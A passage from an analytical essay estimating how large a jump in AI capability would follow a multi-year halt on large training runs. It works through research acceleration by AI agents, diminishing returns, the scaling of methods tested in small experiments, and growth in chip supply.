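Cotra then estimates how much faster researchers must be working for algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. In a simple model where labour and experiment compute matter equally, the rate of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour, so this speedup takes four to nine times as much labour. Sustaining it takes even more, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, and Cotra's rough guess is tenfold. Tenfold here means that every researcher works ten times as fast, which would help much more than hiring ten times as many people.

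Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold, close to Cotra's figure, but self-reports are weak evidence. In an earlier METR experiment, experienced open-source developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. In spring 2026, Anthropic reported a fourfold gain from Mythos. Greenblatt replied in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that employees were very unlikely to be getting four hours of work done in every hour. That doubt looks weaker now, after METR's assessment.

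Better models speed up research, which produces still better models sooner. If this acceleration continues, Cotra's naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project use several methods to forecast when an AI could replace a company's human researchers, with results from February 2027 to mid-2028. Their forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, so they describe the process that a halt would interrupt.

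Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's October 2026 article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal capability index had risen steadily, and a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company attributed the above-trend score of one recent model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more compute and organisational investment. But in an interview that The News International covered in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in recent gains. The remark came with no measurement, so it doesn't overturn the October report. AI may really be speeding up research less at Google DeepMind than at Anthropic, so an acceleration factor from Anthropic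 may be too high for the industry as a whole.

### What carries over into a halt

A halt would freeze the large pretrained models that the agents run on, and new models are a big part of the acceleration. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The pilot was small, covered one task and had no group working without AI, but it isolates the gain from a newer model, which is the kind of gain a halt would stop. The halt would therefore remove the main source of compounding in Cotra's extrapolation, but the speed-up already achieved by its first day would remain.

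Research effort could still grow from that level. Developers could run more copies of the agents on chips freed from large training runs, reduce the compute each copy needs, and build better tools for planning and checking experiments. They could also train the existing models further, or use improved methods to train better small models below the cap. How much of this is possible would depend on the rules, and a limit on pretraining loss would allow far more than a ban on research. The agents would also need some of the same chips as their experiments, so a company that doubled its agents by halving its experiments might gain nothing. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) notes that earlier models of AI takeoff counted "automation compute", which runs the AI workers, separately from experiment compute.

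### Diminishing returns

If ideas get harder to find, an acceleration factor of two adds much less to the stored gain than simple compounding implies. The standard equation for research is

dA/dt = m × g × A^(1−b)

During the halt, algorithmic efficiency, A, grows at a rate of m × g / A^b. A is set to 1 when the halt begins, g is the starting growth rate without agents, m is the acceleration factor, and b sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. This is Whitfill and colleagues' research equation, in which b is written as β, with experimental compute held fixed and m added.

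To solve the equation with m constant, collect the terms in A on one side and integrate from the start of the halt to time T. This gives (A^b − 1)/b = m × g × T, and therefore

A(T) = (1 + b × m × g × T)^(1/b)

In the running example, T is three years and efficiency initially triples every year, so g is ln 3, or about 1.1. With b at an illustrative 0.5 and no agents, A(3) = (1 + 0.5 × 1.1 × 3)², which is about 7. With m = 2, A(3) is about 18.

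| Diminishing returns | m = 1 | m = 2 | m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (b = 0) | 27 | 729 | 19,683 |
| Moderate (b = 0.5) | 7 | 18 | 35 |
| Strong (b = 1) | 4.3 | 7.6 | 10.9 |

Doubling the pace of research during a three-year halt multiplies the stored gain by 27 if there are no diminishing returns, but by only 2.6 if b is 0.5. In both cases, the acceleration factor m and the length of the halt T affect the gain only through their product, so three years of research at double speed bring the same gain as six years without agents. With diminishing returns, the last of those six years add relatively little, so doubling the pace helps less.

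Most of the benefit from agents comes early. With b = 0.5 and m = 2, efficiency rises 4.4-fold in the first year, 2.3-fold in the second and 1.8-fold in the third, compared with 2.4-fold, 1.8-fold and 1.6-fold without agents. By the third year, a developer with agents is improving its methods only slightly faster than one without them, because it has used up many more ideas. To accumulate a 27-fold gain despite these diminishing returns, it would need an acceleration factor of about 2.5 throughout the halt.

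The value of b is very uncertain. In ordinary years, companies hire more people and buy more chips, which hides the growing difficulty of finding ideas. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small model as fast as possible, is a rare example of research at a fixed scale. Prolific contributors estimate that each 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of skilled work, and that figure doesn't seem to have risen much since early 2025. This suggests a low b for the contest. But contributors can borrow ideas from research on much larger models, and a halt would leave them with fewer ideas to borrow.

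Holding m constant is also a simplification, because m would rise along with A if new methods made the agents better. Progress would speed up if m rose faster than A^b, slow down if it rose more slowly, and stay exponential if the two rose at the same rate. The forecasts of rapid takeoff depend on m rising faster than A^b, which is harder to achieve with frozen base models. A lower starting rate, such as the 2-fold to 2.5-fold a year best supported by the fixed-scale evidence, would reduce every figure in the table.

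### Do experiments limit what more researchers can do?

The acceleration factor could rise well above two during a long halt only if extra research labour keeps helping when chips for experiments are scarce. A ban on large runs would leave plenty of compute for experiments. Denain and Wu, writing for Epoch AI, describe the final training run as the last step of a long and expensive exploration. Before that run, a company has already used a great deal of compute on experiments at various scales, synthetic data and models it never releases. The dispute is over how much more progress a far larger research workforce could make with that compute.

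People who think experiments are the bottleneck start from the fact that an idea is worth little until somebody tests it. Agents might write the code for a thousand experiments in the time the chips take to run ten. Economists often represent this with a formula in which each input limits the usefulness of the other:

R = (½ × L^ρ + ½ × X^ρ)^(1/ρ)

R is the pace of research, L is labour and X is experiment compute, all set to 1 at the start. ρ measures how easily one input can replace the other. As ρ approaches zero, the formula becomes the square root of L × X, which is Cotra's simple model. When ρ is negative, a fixed X puts a ceiling on R, however many researchers there are.

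| Research labour | ρ = 0 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| 100 times as much | 10 | 6.0 | 3.3 |
| Unlimited | No ceiling | 32 | 4 |

At a tenfold increase in labour, roughly where Cotra places Anthropic, the three versions give similar results, so even a precise measurement of today's acceleration would do little to show which is right. Their results diverge at a hundredfold increase. If a developer kept that much labour for all three years with b at 0.5, the stored gain would be about 300-fold with ρ = 0 but only about 40-fold with ρ = −0.5.

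The main objection to a low ceiling is historical. Experiment compute has grown by many orders of magnitude over the past decade, while the research workforce has grown much less. If ρ were as low as −0.5, labour should by now be so scarce that extra chips are nearly worthless, and companies should be spending a shrinking share of their budgets on compute. Instead, they pay very high salaries for top researchers and still want more chips. This is hard to explain unless compute and labour each remain useful as the other grows, which would put ρ closer to zero.

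People who think compute will be a bottleneck reply that we should count experiments near the scale of the frontier, not total FLOP, because small experiments can mislead. Suppose a useful experiment takes 1% as much compute as a frontier training run. The number a company can run is then 100 times its total experiment compute divided by the compute of one frontier run. Experiment compute and the compute of a frontier run have grown together, so this number has barely changed and may have fallen. On this view, no past period shows what happens when research labour grows a hundredfold and the supply of useful experiments doesn't.

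A thought experiment makes it harder to accept that near-frontier experiments are close to a strict limit on research today. Imagine a company with all of OpenAI's chips whose researchers think ten times more slowly. If the limit were that strict, these researchers would have far more compute than they could use, and extra chips wouldn't help them. Yet they could surely use the chips to search automatically through thousands of model designs, or to run every test at a larger scale. So compute can replace some thinking, and it would be odd if thinking could never replace some compute. Researchers could obviously save compute by designing better experiments and stopping failing ones early.

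If algorithmic research needs near-frontier experiments, a halt that let companies keep buying chips would loosen the compute bottleneck. The frontier run would stop growing, so each additional chip would allow more experiments at 1% of that run's size. A strict cap on the size of runs could tighten the bottleneck again. If the last frontier run used 10^26 FLOP, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would barely allow experiments at 1% of that scale, and a cap of 10^23 FLOP would ban them, no matter how many chips a company owned.

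Slow experiments make it hard to fit a year's progress into days, but they matter less during a long halt. Even if each test takes two weeks and depends on the result of the previous one, a team can complete 78 in three years.

### Who gets the credit for Anthropic's speed-up?

The same dispute affects how to read METR's 80% figure. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic would have had a strong reason to give its faster researchers more compute for experiments. Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's model, in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If AI makes researchers K times as productive and the company also increases experiment compute K-fold, progress speeds up K-fold, with labour contributing 55% of the effect on a logarithmic scale and compute 45%. Dividing METR's 80% in these proportions attributes about 44%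 of the acceleration to AI and 36% to compute, leaving 20% for everything else.

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, which is separate from compute for experiments. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Tadepalli accepts this but thinks it is because Anthropic can add experiment compute when it needs to. He quotes an Anthropic researcher who was "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code."

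Tadepalli's split depends on how easily Anthropic could get more compute. Extra chips for research must be bought or taken from training and serving customers. If the cost of extra compute rose steeply, Anthropic would have added less of it, and more of the credit would go to AI. Tadepalli calculates that AI's share would reach 80% only if that cost rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling of compute. METR may also have counted the added experiments as an effect of AI, since nobody could have used them without the agents. If so, Tadepalli and METR mostly disagree about whether to credit those experiments to AI or to compute.

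A ban on large training runs would leave both the agents and the experiment chips in place, so research would begin the halt at its sped-up pace whichever of them produced the speed-up. Their relative contributions matter more for how much research speeds up after that. In Greenblatt's model, increasing labour another tenfold speeds up research 3.5-fold if experiment compute stays fixed, and tenfold if compute rises as well. Tadepalli concludes that the case for limiting research compute is stronger than METR's 80% figure suggests. Such a limit would restrict the algorithmic gains that build up during the halt, even if the number of agents kept growing.

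### Coding and judgement

Research also requires deciding what to try, and AI is worse at that than at writing code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes Claude as already matching or outperforming skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but large gaps remain when it has to use its own judgement to choose goals. Coding may improve first because tests show within minutes whether a program works, while it can take months to learn whether a research direction was worth pursuing. Developers therefore have much less feedback for training judgement.

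When agents speed up only some research tasks, the remaining tasks can limit how much faster research goes. Suppose researchers spend half their time writing code and half choosing experiments and interpreting results. If agents made only the coding instant, and neither kind of work could replace the other, research would go twice as fast. Anthropic reports that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If coding and other work could partly replace each other, with equal weight on each, an eightfold increase in coding would make a researcher about 2.8 times as productive (the square root of eight). The real gain could be smaller, because agents write longer programs than people do, and many programs that nobody would have bothered to write by hand.

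Fast coding can make up for some poor judgement. Another Anthropic researcher quoted by Tadepalli says that people can now "spam 10 ideas" and see which ones work. But this method uses extra compute in place of careful choice, and compute for experiments may be the scarcest input during a halt. When a team can run only a few large tests, choosing the right ones matters more than coding them quickly.

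Agents working alone on the NanoGPT speedrun show how this could limit them. The better ones beat human experts on budgets up to about $3,000 but fell behind on larger ones. They seemed to find the improvements within their reach fairly quickly and then struggle. If research during a halt went the same way, the acceleration factor would start high and fall, and the formula with a constant m would overstate the gain. However, the oldest model tested was GPT-5, which found no real improvement, and the newest were GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, which found significant ones.

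AI agents' judgement is improving too, though it lags behind their coding. The AI Futures Project tracks "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments. In the median case of its model, fitted to METR's estimate, the best AI systems had already matched a median researcher by September 2026. If the recent trend continues in a straight line, they would pass the best human researchers in July or September 2027. When a halt begins could therefore matter as much as how long it lasts. Agents trained before a halt in early 2027 might code superbly but still need people to choose the direction of research, while those trained before a halt a year later might not.

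## Whether the stored gains arrive at once when large training resumes

People and AI agents would test almost every stored method on models far smaller than the first one trained after the halt. E in the formula for the jump is the efficiency gain at full scale, so it could be smaller or larger than the gain researchers measured.

### Methods that lose their advantage

Gains from a better optimiser, the rule that adjusts a model's parameters during training, can shrink as models grow. Developers have long used an optimiser called AdamW, and researchers have repeatedly claimed that replacements train models up to twice as fast. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared AdamW with ten alternatives and tuned each one carefully. The best were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on models with 0.1 billion parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast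 at 1.2 billion. Some of the claimed speedup came from earlier tests that had often used a badly tuned AdamW. Changing one setting, the learning rate, made AdamW up to twice as fast on a small model.

Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, think the gain fades because researchers scale the settings wrongly. The best settings change as a model grows, and searching for them again in a very large model takes too much compute, so Qiu and colleagues worked out rules for adjusting them. With these rules, Muon and two similar optimisers stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, but the advantage quickly vanished when the settings were scaled incorrectly.

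Neither team tested models anywhere near the frontier, although one developer has used a version of Muon to train Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters. After a halt, a sound method can fail in its first large run because someone extrapolated its settings badly. Even small errors matter, because loss falls so slowly as compute grows that a 2% change in loss can be equivalent to a 40% change in compute, by Qiu and colleagues' estimate.

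### Methods that gain from scale

Multi-query attention looked minor in 2019 but became important later. A language model keeps a record of the earlier text to consult as it writes. Usually, many parallel parts of the attention mechanism each keep their own record, but multi-query attention saves memory by making them share one. In the original tests, training took about as long as before and the model's predictions got slightly worse. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) explains that researchers mostly tried the method on small models, where memory wasn't a major constraint. Memory was a major constraint in larger models, and developers used the method in PaLM, Falcon and StarCoder.

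The main saving comes when the model generates text, which was up to twelve times as fast in the 2019 tests. Pretraining loss doesn't reflect this speedup. But reinforcement learning requires a model to generate a lot of text, so faster generation allows more training on the same chips. During a halt, researchers who ranked methods by their effect on loss in small models could easily discard a similar method.

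Forecasts conflict on whether mixture-of-experts models gain or lose their advantage over ordinary "dense" models as they get larger. Two papers from 2022 concluded that the advantage narrowed with size, and one of them that it could eventually reverse. In *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024) attributed these results to two assumptions, a fixed amount of training and a fixed size for each expert (a separate part of the network). When they let both vary, the advantage widened. They estimate that the compute saving rises from 20-fold at 10^20 FLOP to more than 40-fold above 10^25. The second figure is a long extrapolation, since their largest model had 3.7 billion parameters.

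Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) found a smaller saving in *Towards Greater Leverage*, but they tested their forecast. They trained more than 300 models and fitted a formula to experiments of up to 3 × 10^20 FLOP, which predicted a saving of more than sevenfold at 10^22 FLOP. They then trained a model that uses 0.85 billion parameters for each token, and it slightly outperformed a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters trained on the same text. Careful small experiments can therefore predict a scale-dependent gain, at least when the large run is about thirty times the size of the largest experiment.

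A strict cap would leave a much wider gap. Suppose it limited experiments to 10^22 FLOP and the first large run used 10^26. The table shows how much larger a method's gain would be in that run than in the largest experiment, if the gain grew at the rates estimated for past methods.

| Estimated growth | Gain multiplies with each tenfold increase in compute by | Extra factor at 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
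| Mixture of experts, Krajewski and colleagues | 1.15 | 1.7 |
| Mixture of experts, Tian and colleagues | 1.26 | 2.5 |
| Transformer compared with the LSTM, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 1.9 | 13 |

Developers already use both methods, so these surprises have happened. The table only suggests how much a new method could exceed its test results.

### The 2025 experiments

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) tried to separate methods that help at every scale (compute-independent) from those that help mainly in large runs (compute-dependent). They trained small versions of GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, adding one method at a time to a plain baseline. Each run lasted 50,000 steps, about a twelfth of the length of a complete full-size run with the same code.

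The team measured how many steps a modified model took to reach the baseline's final loss. A gain of 2 means it needed half as many steps as the baseline, and a gain below 1 means the method made training less efficient. If the modified model never reached that loss, they compared how long the two models took to reach the modified model's best loss.

| Method | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
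|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention (each word consults only some earlier words) | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| FlashAttention (the same arithmetic with less memory traffic) | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Layer normalisation (keeps signals in the network at a steady size) | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings (encode word order) | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| The last three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |

The first two methods, which the team had classed as compute-dependent, did badly in the smaller model, but in the larger one they did almost as well as training without them. A researcher who could train only the smaller model would have rejected both. The other three methods are supposed to be compute-independent, but their combined gain fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size.

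Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend, and short runs may favour methods that mainly speed up early training. Some of the results are also hard to reconcile. Multi-query and sparse attention both reached a lower loss than the baseline in the larger model, so their gains should be at least 1 by the team's definition. If the losses are right, both methods improved with scale even more than the table suggests.

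The team used published results to estimate the gains from the biggest advances, at 20- to 50-fold for the Transformer and 7- to 11-fold for mixture of experts. Josephson thinks compute-dependent methods account for perhaps 99% of the total historical gain, and concludes that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and test.

These advances did not necessarily require frontier compute. The 20-fold figure for the Transformer comes from a training run of 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP that matched the performance of an older design trained with 7.7 × 10^19 FLOP. Even a cap of 10^22 FLOP would allow both runs. Researchers could have discovered the Transformer during a halt and known that it was good, but they would have underestimated how good it would become.

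Josephson reports Davidson's related objection that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company may now use dozens or hundreds of H100s, enough to show which methods improve with scale. If so, a halt that allowed these experiments would leave researchers with much better-tested methods than one that banned them.

### A wider range and a lower centre

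Suppose researchers end a halt with methods that together give an eightfold gain in the largest experiments allowed. That result is compatible with values of E that differ about tenfold. E is 2.8 if the gain shrinks by about half on a logarithmic scale, as it did for Sanderson and colleagues' combination, and 8 if the gain carries over fully. E is about 29 if one of the methods improves with scale as the Transformer did and the first large run is 100 times the size of the experiments.

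Developers can drop a method that fails, so at worst it adds nothing and wastes the resources used to test it. There is no similar limit on how much a good method can improve with scale, so a few very large gains could pull the average jump well above the typical one.

The way researchers select methods during a halt would lower the typical jump. They would keep whatever looked good in small models, including methods that did well by luck or only suit small models. They would discard methods that do badly at first, as sparse attention did in the 2025 experiments. The stored methods would include too many whose gains shrink with scale and too few whose gains grow. The most likely value of E would therefore be below the measured gain, though a much larger value would remain possible.

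A long halt could make this bias worse. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) suggests that past methods favoured large runs partly because developers kept training larger models. Researchers who expected a cap to last for years would have more reason to look for methods that get the most out of small runs, as academic labs already do to some extent. Such methods would improve the models permitted during the halt but might add little to a large model afterwards.

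### How long the first run would take

Developers can't benefit from a better pretraining method until they have trained a model with it. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) puts a frontier training run at about three months. A developer that started a run on the day the halt ended would have a new pretrained model a few months later, and would then need more time for reinforcement learning and testing.

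The note tentatively concludes that retraining would not stop AI systems from improving their successors faster and faster, because developers can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training instead of making the model smarter. On its middle estimates, software efficiency must double five times without retraining before the pace of progress doubles. With retraining, it must double six times, because developers use the extra doubling to halve the length of the training run. The acceleration therefore takes about 20% longer.

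A simple simulation in the same note gives much longer delays. The acceleration takes about three times as long if the first run lasts 100 days, and about twice as long if it lasts 30. The simulation starts with long runs, whereas the 20% estimate assumes that developers have already been shortening them. Forethought calls all this work rough and says it has limited confidence in it.

Training runs might be long after a halt ended, but developers would already have the algorithmic improvements and would need only one run to use them. Retraining would delay the jump by months without making it smaller.

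A company in a hurry could choose a shorter run. With a 27-fold efficiency gain and the same chips, a 90-day run would have 27 times the effective compute of the last 90-day run before the halt. A ten-day run would use a ninth as much physical compute and still have three times the effective compute of the old run. If the company released the ten-day model first, the gains would arrive in two steps. Adding chips couldn't shorten runs indefinitely, because some of the computation has to happen in sequence, according to *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation.

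### Combining methods for the first time

The first large run could also combine methods that nobody had used together at that scale. Their gains might overlap, as many did in the MIT team's ablations, but Sanderson and colleagues' three methods kept almost all of their separate gains when used together. Multiplying those gains gives 3.65 for the smaller model and 1.92 for the larger one, close to the measured combined gains of 3.48 and 1.80. Forecasters therefore can't apply a standard discount for overlap.

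Researchers could measure much of the overlap in small models before the halt ended. Predicting whether the whole recipe would work in a large run would be harder, because the best settings for one method may not suit another. For example, Wen and colleagues found that the best weight decay, a setting that keeps parameters small, was about 0.6 for one optimiser and 0.1 for AdamW. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports that it was nearly impossible to scale up a Transformer trained with an older optimiser and a batch size above 128. Early results from a large run can also mislead, since the ranking of two optimisers can reverse late in training.

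Trial runs would catch many of these failures. If the full run takes 90 days, a trial with a tenth of the compute takes nine days on the same chips, and one with a hundredth takes less than a day. In under two months, a developer could test thirty combinations at a hundredth of full scale and three at a tenth. Untested combinations are therefore more likely to delay the gains by a few months, or spoil a first attempt, than to reduce them permanently. OpenAI's delayed but rapid progress in pretraining may be an example, if gw's account is right.

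Trial runs would also let developers reconsider methods that had failed in small models. They might find some of the best ones too late for the first large run and use them in the second or third. The jump, measured only at the first new run, would then understate the gains stored during the halt.

### More chips

The growth in physical compute, H, could add as much to the jump as better methods do. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The signs of a further slowdown aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips.

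This is the growth in new sales, but the total stock of computing capacity is currently growing at a similar rate. It grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If the stock grew 2.5-fold a year for three years, it would be about 16 times as large. H would also be about 16 if the largest run used the same share of the stock for the same length of time.

The largest training run might grow faster or slower than the stock of chips, because it needs many chips that can work closely together. Epoch AI found that the computing capacity of the largest data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024, which would mean about 35-fold growth in three years. It estimated that power capacity doubles every ten months, which would mean about 12-fold growth over the same period. Companies might build fewer giant sites during a halt, since large training runs are one reason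 to want them. But they would still need chips to serve customers and run research agents, and could move many of those chips to training when the halt ended.

If a halt also capped chip production, H would depend on the type of cap. At the current growth rate, the latest quarter's sales make up about a fifth of the stock of chips. Holding sales at that level for three years would make the stock about 3.5 times as large. To keep H near 1, governments would have to limit how many chips a single run could use, or stop nearly all sales except those that replace worn-out chips.

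A cap on production would also reduce E, because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments and scale-dependent methods would have less room to improve. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a scale-dependent method steepens the line relating capability to the logarithm of compute, so its benefit grows with the training budget. If a method's gain grew with compute as fast as the Transformer's did, it would be about 2.2 times larger in a run 16 times larger.

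Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which better algorithms don't help at all until training compute catches up with them. If compute is measured relative to the last old run, their formula becomes

capability = min(A, H) × H

A is the quality of the algorithms, and both A and H are 1 when the halt begins. Suppose A rises to 27 during the halt. If the first new run is the same size as the last old one, capability stays at 1. If the run is 16 times as large, capability rises to 16 × 16 = 256. Real methods are unlikely to behave this starkly, but the example shows why forecasters can't always estimate E and H separately and then multiply them.

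Extra chips would also shorten the first run. With 16 times as many chips, a developer could repeat a 90-day run in about six days if the work divided perfectly among them. Without the extra chips, it would still take 90 days unless the developer used some of its efficiency gain to shorten the run.

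## Estimates for a three-year halt

Nobody has published a forecast of the jump after a halt of several years. The figures below are only an illustration, calculated by putting the estimates for algorithms, AI research agents and chips into the formula J = E × H. The calculation is for a halt that lasts exactly three years and ends completely on a single day.

The calculation also assumes that every method researchers find during the halt works as well in a large run as it did in their tests. It assumes that developers keep enough chips for experiments throughout the halt, and that the first large run afterward uses all of the new methods, none of which has reached users before then. Most of these assumptions would probably be false in a real halt, usually in ways that shrink the jump, though a few methods that work better in large runs than in tests could make it much larger.

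### Seven cases

In the slowest case, efficiency doubles every 13 months, the rate Forethought gives for training runs that don't grow, so it rises by a factor of 2^(36/13), or 6.8, over three years. If efficiency triples every year, the three-year gain is 27-fold, and at the sixfold yearly rate from broad benchmarks it is 216-fold. If research agents double the pace of progress throughout, three years bring six years' worth of gains, which raises the totals for the threefold and sixfold rates to 729 and 46,656. The other two cases start at the threefold rate but assume that ideas get harder to find (b = 0.5 in the research equation), and the gain is then 7-fold without agents and 18-fold with them.

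The physical compute multiplier, H, is 1 if the first run after the halt is the same size as the last one before it. If the largest possible run instead grows 2.5-fold a year along with the supply of AI chips, H is 2.5³ = 15.6.

If training compute grew fourfold a year before the halt and algorithms improved threefold, effective compute grew twelvefold a year. A J-fold jump then equals ln J / ln 12 years of earlier progress, so a 27-fold jump equals 3.30/2.48, or 1.3 years. The same jump equaled 1.5 years in the first section's example because compute grew only threefold a year there. In the rows where algorithms improve sixfold a year, effective compute grew 24-fold a year before the halt, so the divisor is ln 24.

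| Algorithmic research during the halt | Jump with no growth in compute (J = E) | Years of earlier progress | Jump with compute growing 2.5-fold a year | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 13 months | 6.8 | 0.8 | 107 | 1.9 |
| Threefold at first, ideas get harder to find | 7 | 0.8 | 110 | 1.9 |
| The same, with agents doubling the pace | 18 | 1.2 | 290 | 2.3 |
| Threefold every year | 27 | 1.3 | 420 | 2.4 |
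| The same, with agents doubling the pace | 729 | 2.7 | 11,400 | 3.8 |
| Sixfold every year | 216 | 1.7 | 3,400 | 2.6 |
| The same, with agents doubling the pace | 46,656 | 3.4 | 729,000 | 4.2 |

Because the halt lasts three years, a figure above 3 means that the first new model is ahead of the old trend. The table has three such figures, all from cases where agents double the pace of research for the whole halt without running short of ideas. In the plain threefold case with growing compute, developers make 2.4 years of progress in one step, which leaves them seven months behind the old trend.

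The last two rows probably overstate what would arrive at once. The sixfold rate includes improvements made after pretraining, many of which would reach existing models during the halt. If pretraining methods improve threefold a year and later training adds the remaining factor of two, users would already have an 8-fold gain by the end of the halt. The first large run would then add a 27-fold gain, rather than the full 216-fold.

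The first two rows nearly match by coincidence. The 13-month doubling time accounts for runs not growing, while the other row accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Both adjustments could be right, and combining them by starting the research equation at the slower rate gives a stored gain of only 3.8 without agents and 8.5 with agents at double pace. With growing compute, the jumps would then be about 60-fold and 130-fold, or 1.6 and 2.0 years of earlier progress.

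### When would the first new model beat the old trend?

Before the halt, training runs in this example grew fourfold a year, but the supply of chips grows only 2.5-fold. Faster algorithmic progress has to make up the difference if the first new model is to reach the old trend. With an acceleration factor of m and a halt of T years, the two are level when

(2.5 × 3^m)^T = (4 × 3)^T

The length of the halt, T, cancels out, leaving 3^m = 4.8, so m = ln 4.8 / ln 3, or about 1.4. If agents keep algorithmic progress more than 1.4 times as fast as it would be without them, the new model will be above the trend however long the halt lasts. If compute doesn't grow at all, m has to exceed about 2.3.

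Anthropic seems to have passed the break-even acceleration factor of 1.4 already. Algorithms supply a little under half of the progress in this example, so improving them 1.4 times as fast makes overall progress about 1.2 times as fast. The AI Futures Project estimates that AI has sped up Anthropic's overall progress 1.7-fold. METR's estimate, which also describes overall progress, falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included, as Lorica notes. If AI supplied 80% of the extra pace, 1.4 would correspond to an acceleration factor of about 1.7 for algorithms, still above the break-even. The bottom of METR's range, 1.1, would correspond to a factor of about 1.2, which is below it.

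AI may have contributed less than that. After METR published its assessment, nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running page of short posts, that OpenAI's scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index also began to rise about twice as fast in 2024. Coding agents were too weak then to have caused the change, which is usually attributed to OpenAI starting large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. Anthropic's scores sped up by a similar amount in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit later. In that case, m could be close to 1, and a three-year halt would leave AI behind schedule even with growing compute.

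Reinforcement learning doesn't change pretraining loss, so it can't explain a faster fall in that loss. Techkoll reports that, according to METR, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. Better pretraining methods would produce a faster fall whether people or agents found them, so the loss curve can't show how much of the work the agents did.

The factor also has to stay above break-even for the whole halt. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that Anthropic's speedup rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of compute for experiments would cancel the benefit of extra research labour. He thinks the shortage could still limit progress later, which would matter in a long halt.

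Diminishing returns raise the break-even acceleration factor much more. With b = 0.5, it has to average 2.2 over a one-year halt, 5.8 over three years and 18 over five, because the first new model has to match the trend that new staff and chips would have sustained. Scale dependence also raises the break-even factor, to between 1.7 and 2.3 even without diminishing returns, if algorithms improve only 2-fold to 2.5-fold a year when runs can't grow.

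Slower growth in compute before the halt could shift the break-even the other way. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), reports a post in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish put most of the company's 2026 models below 10^26 FLOP, and many far below. Compute would have to grow only about 1.7-fold a year to go from GPT-4's 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 2023 to 10^26 in 2026. If that had been the trend, a run scaled up in line with the chip supply would exceed it, and the new model would end up ahead even if algorithmic research ran at two-thirds of its normal pace. This rough comparison keeps the threefold rate for algorithms, although a developer that gets so much from small runs has probably been improving its algorithms faster than that.

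### Which input matters most

The case with an 18-fold efficiency gain and growing compute, which combines research agents with diminishing returns, gives a jump of about 290. Changing one input at a time from this case shows how much each input matters.

| Input | Low value | Jump | High value | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the halt | 1 year | 11 | 5 years | 4,100 |
| Diminishing returns | Strong (b = 1) | 120 | None (b = 0) | 11,400 |
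| Growth of the largest run | None | 18 | Fourfold a year | 1,200 |
| How well the stored methods scale | Gain halves on a log scale | 67 | One method improves as the Transformer did | 1,000 |
| Starting rate for algorithms | 1.5-fold a year | 77 | 4-fold a year | 420 |
| Acceleration factor | 1 | 110 | 3 | 550 |

The length of the halt has the largest effect, because a longer halt raises both E and H. It is also the only input that governments might know in advance. Among the unknowns, diminishing returns matter most. Raising b from 0 to 1 changes the jump almost a hundredfold, while tripling the acceleration factor changes it only fivefold.

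The effect of the acceleration factor depends on how quickly returns to research diminish. Without diminishing returns, tripling the factor would multiply the stored gain by 729. Measuring precisely how much agents speed up research today would therefore do little to narrow estimates of the jump unless we also knew how quickly they would use up the available ideas.

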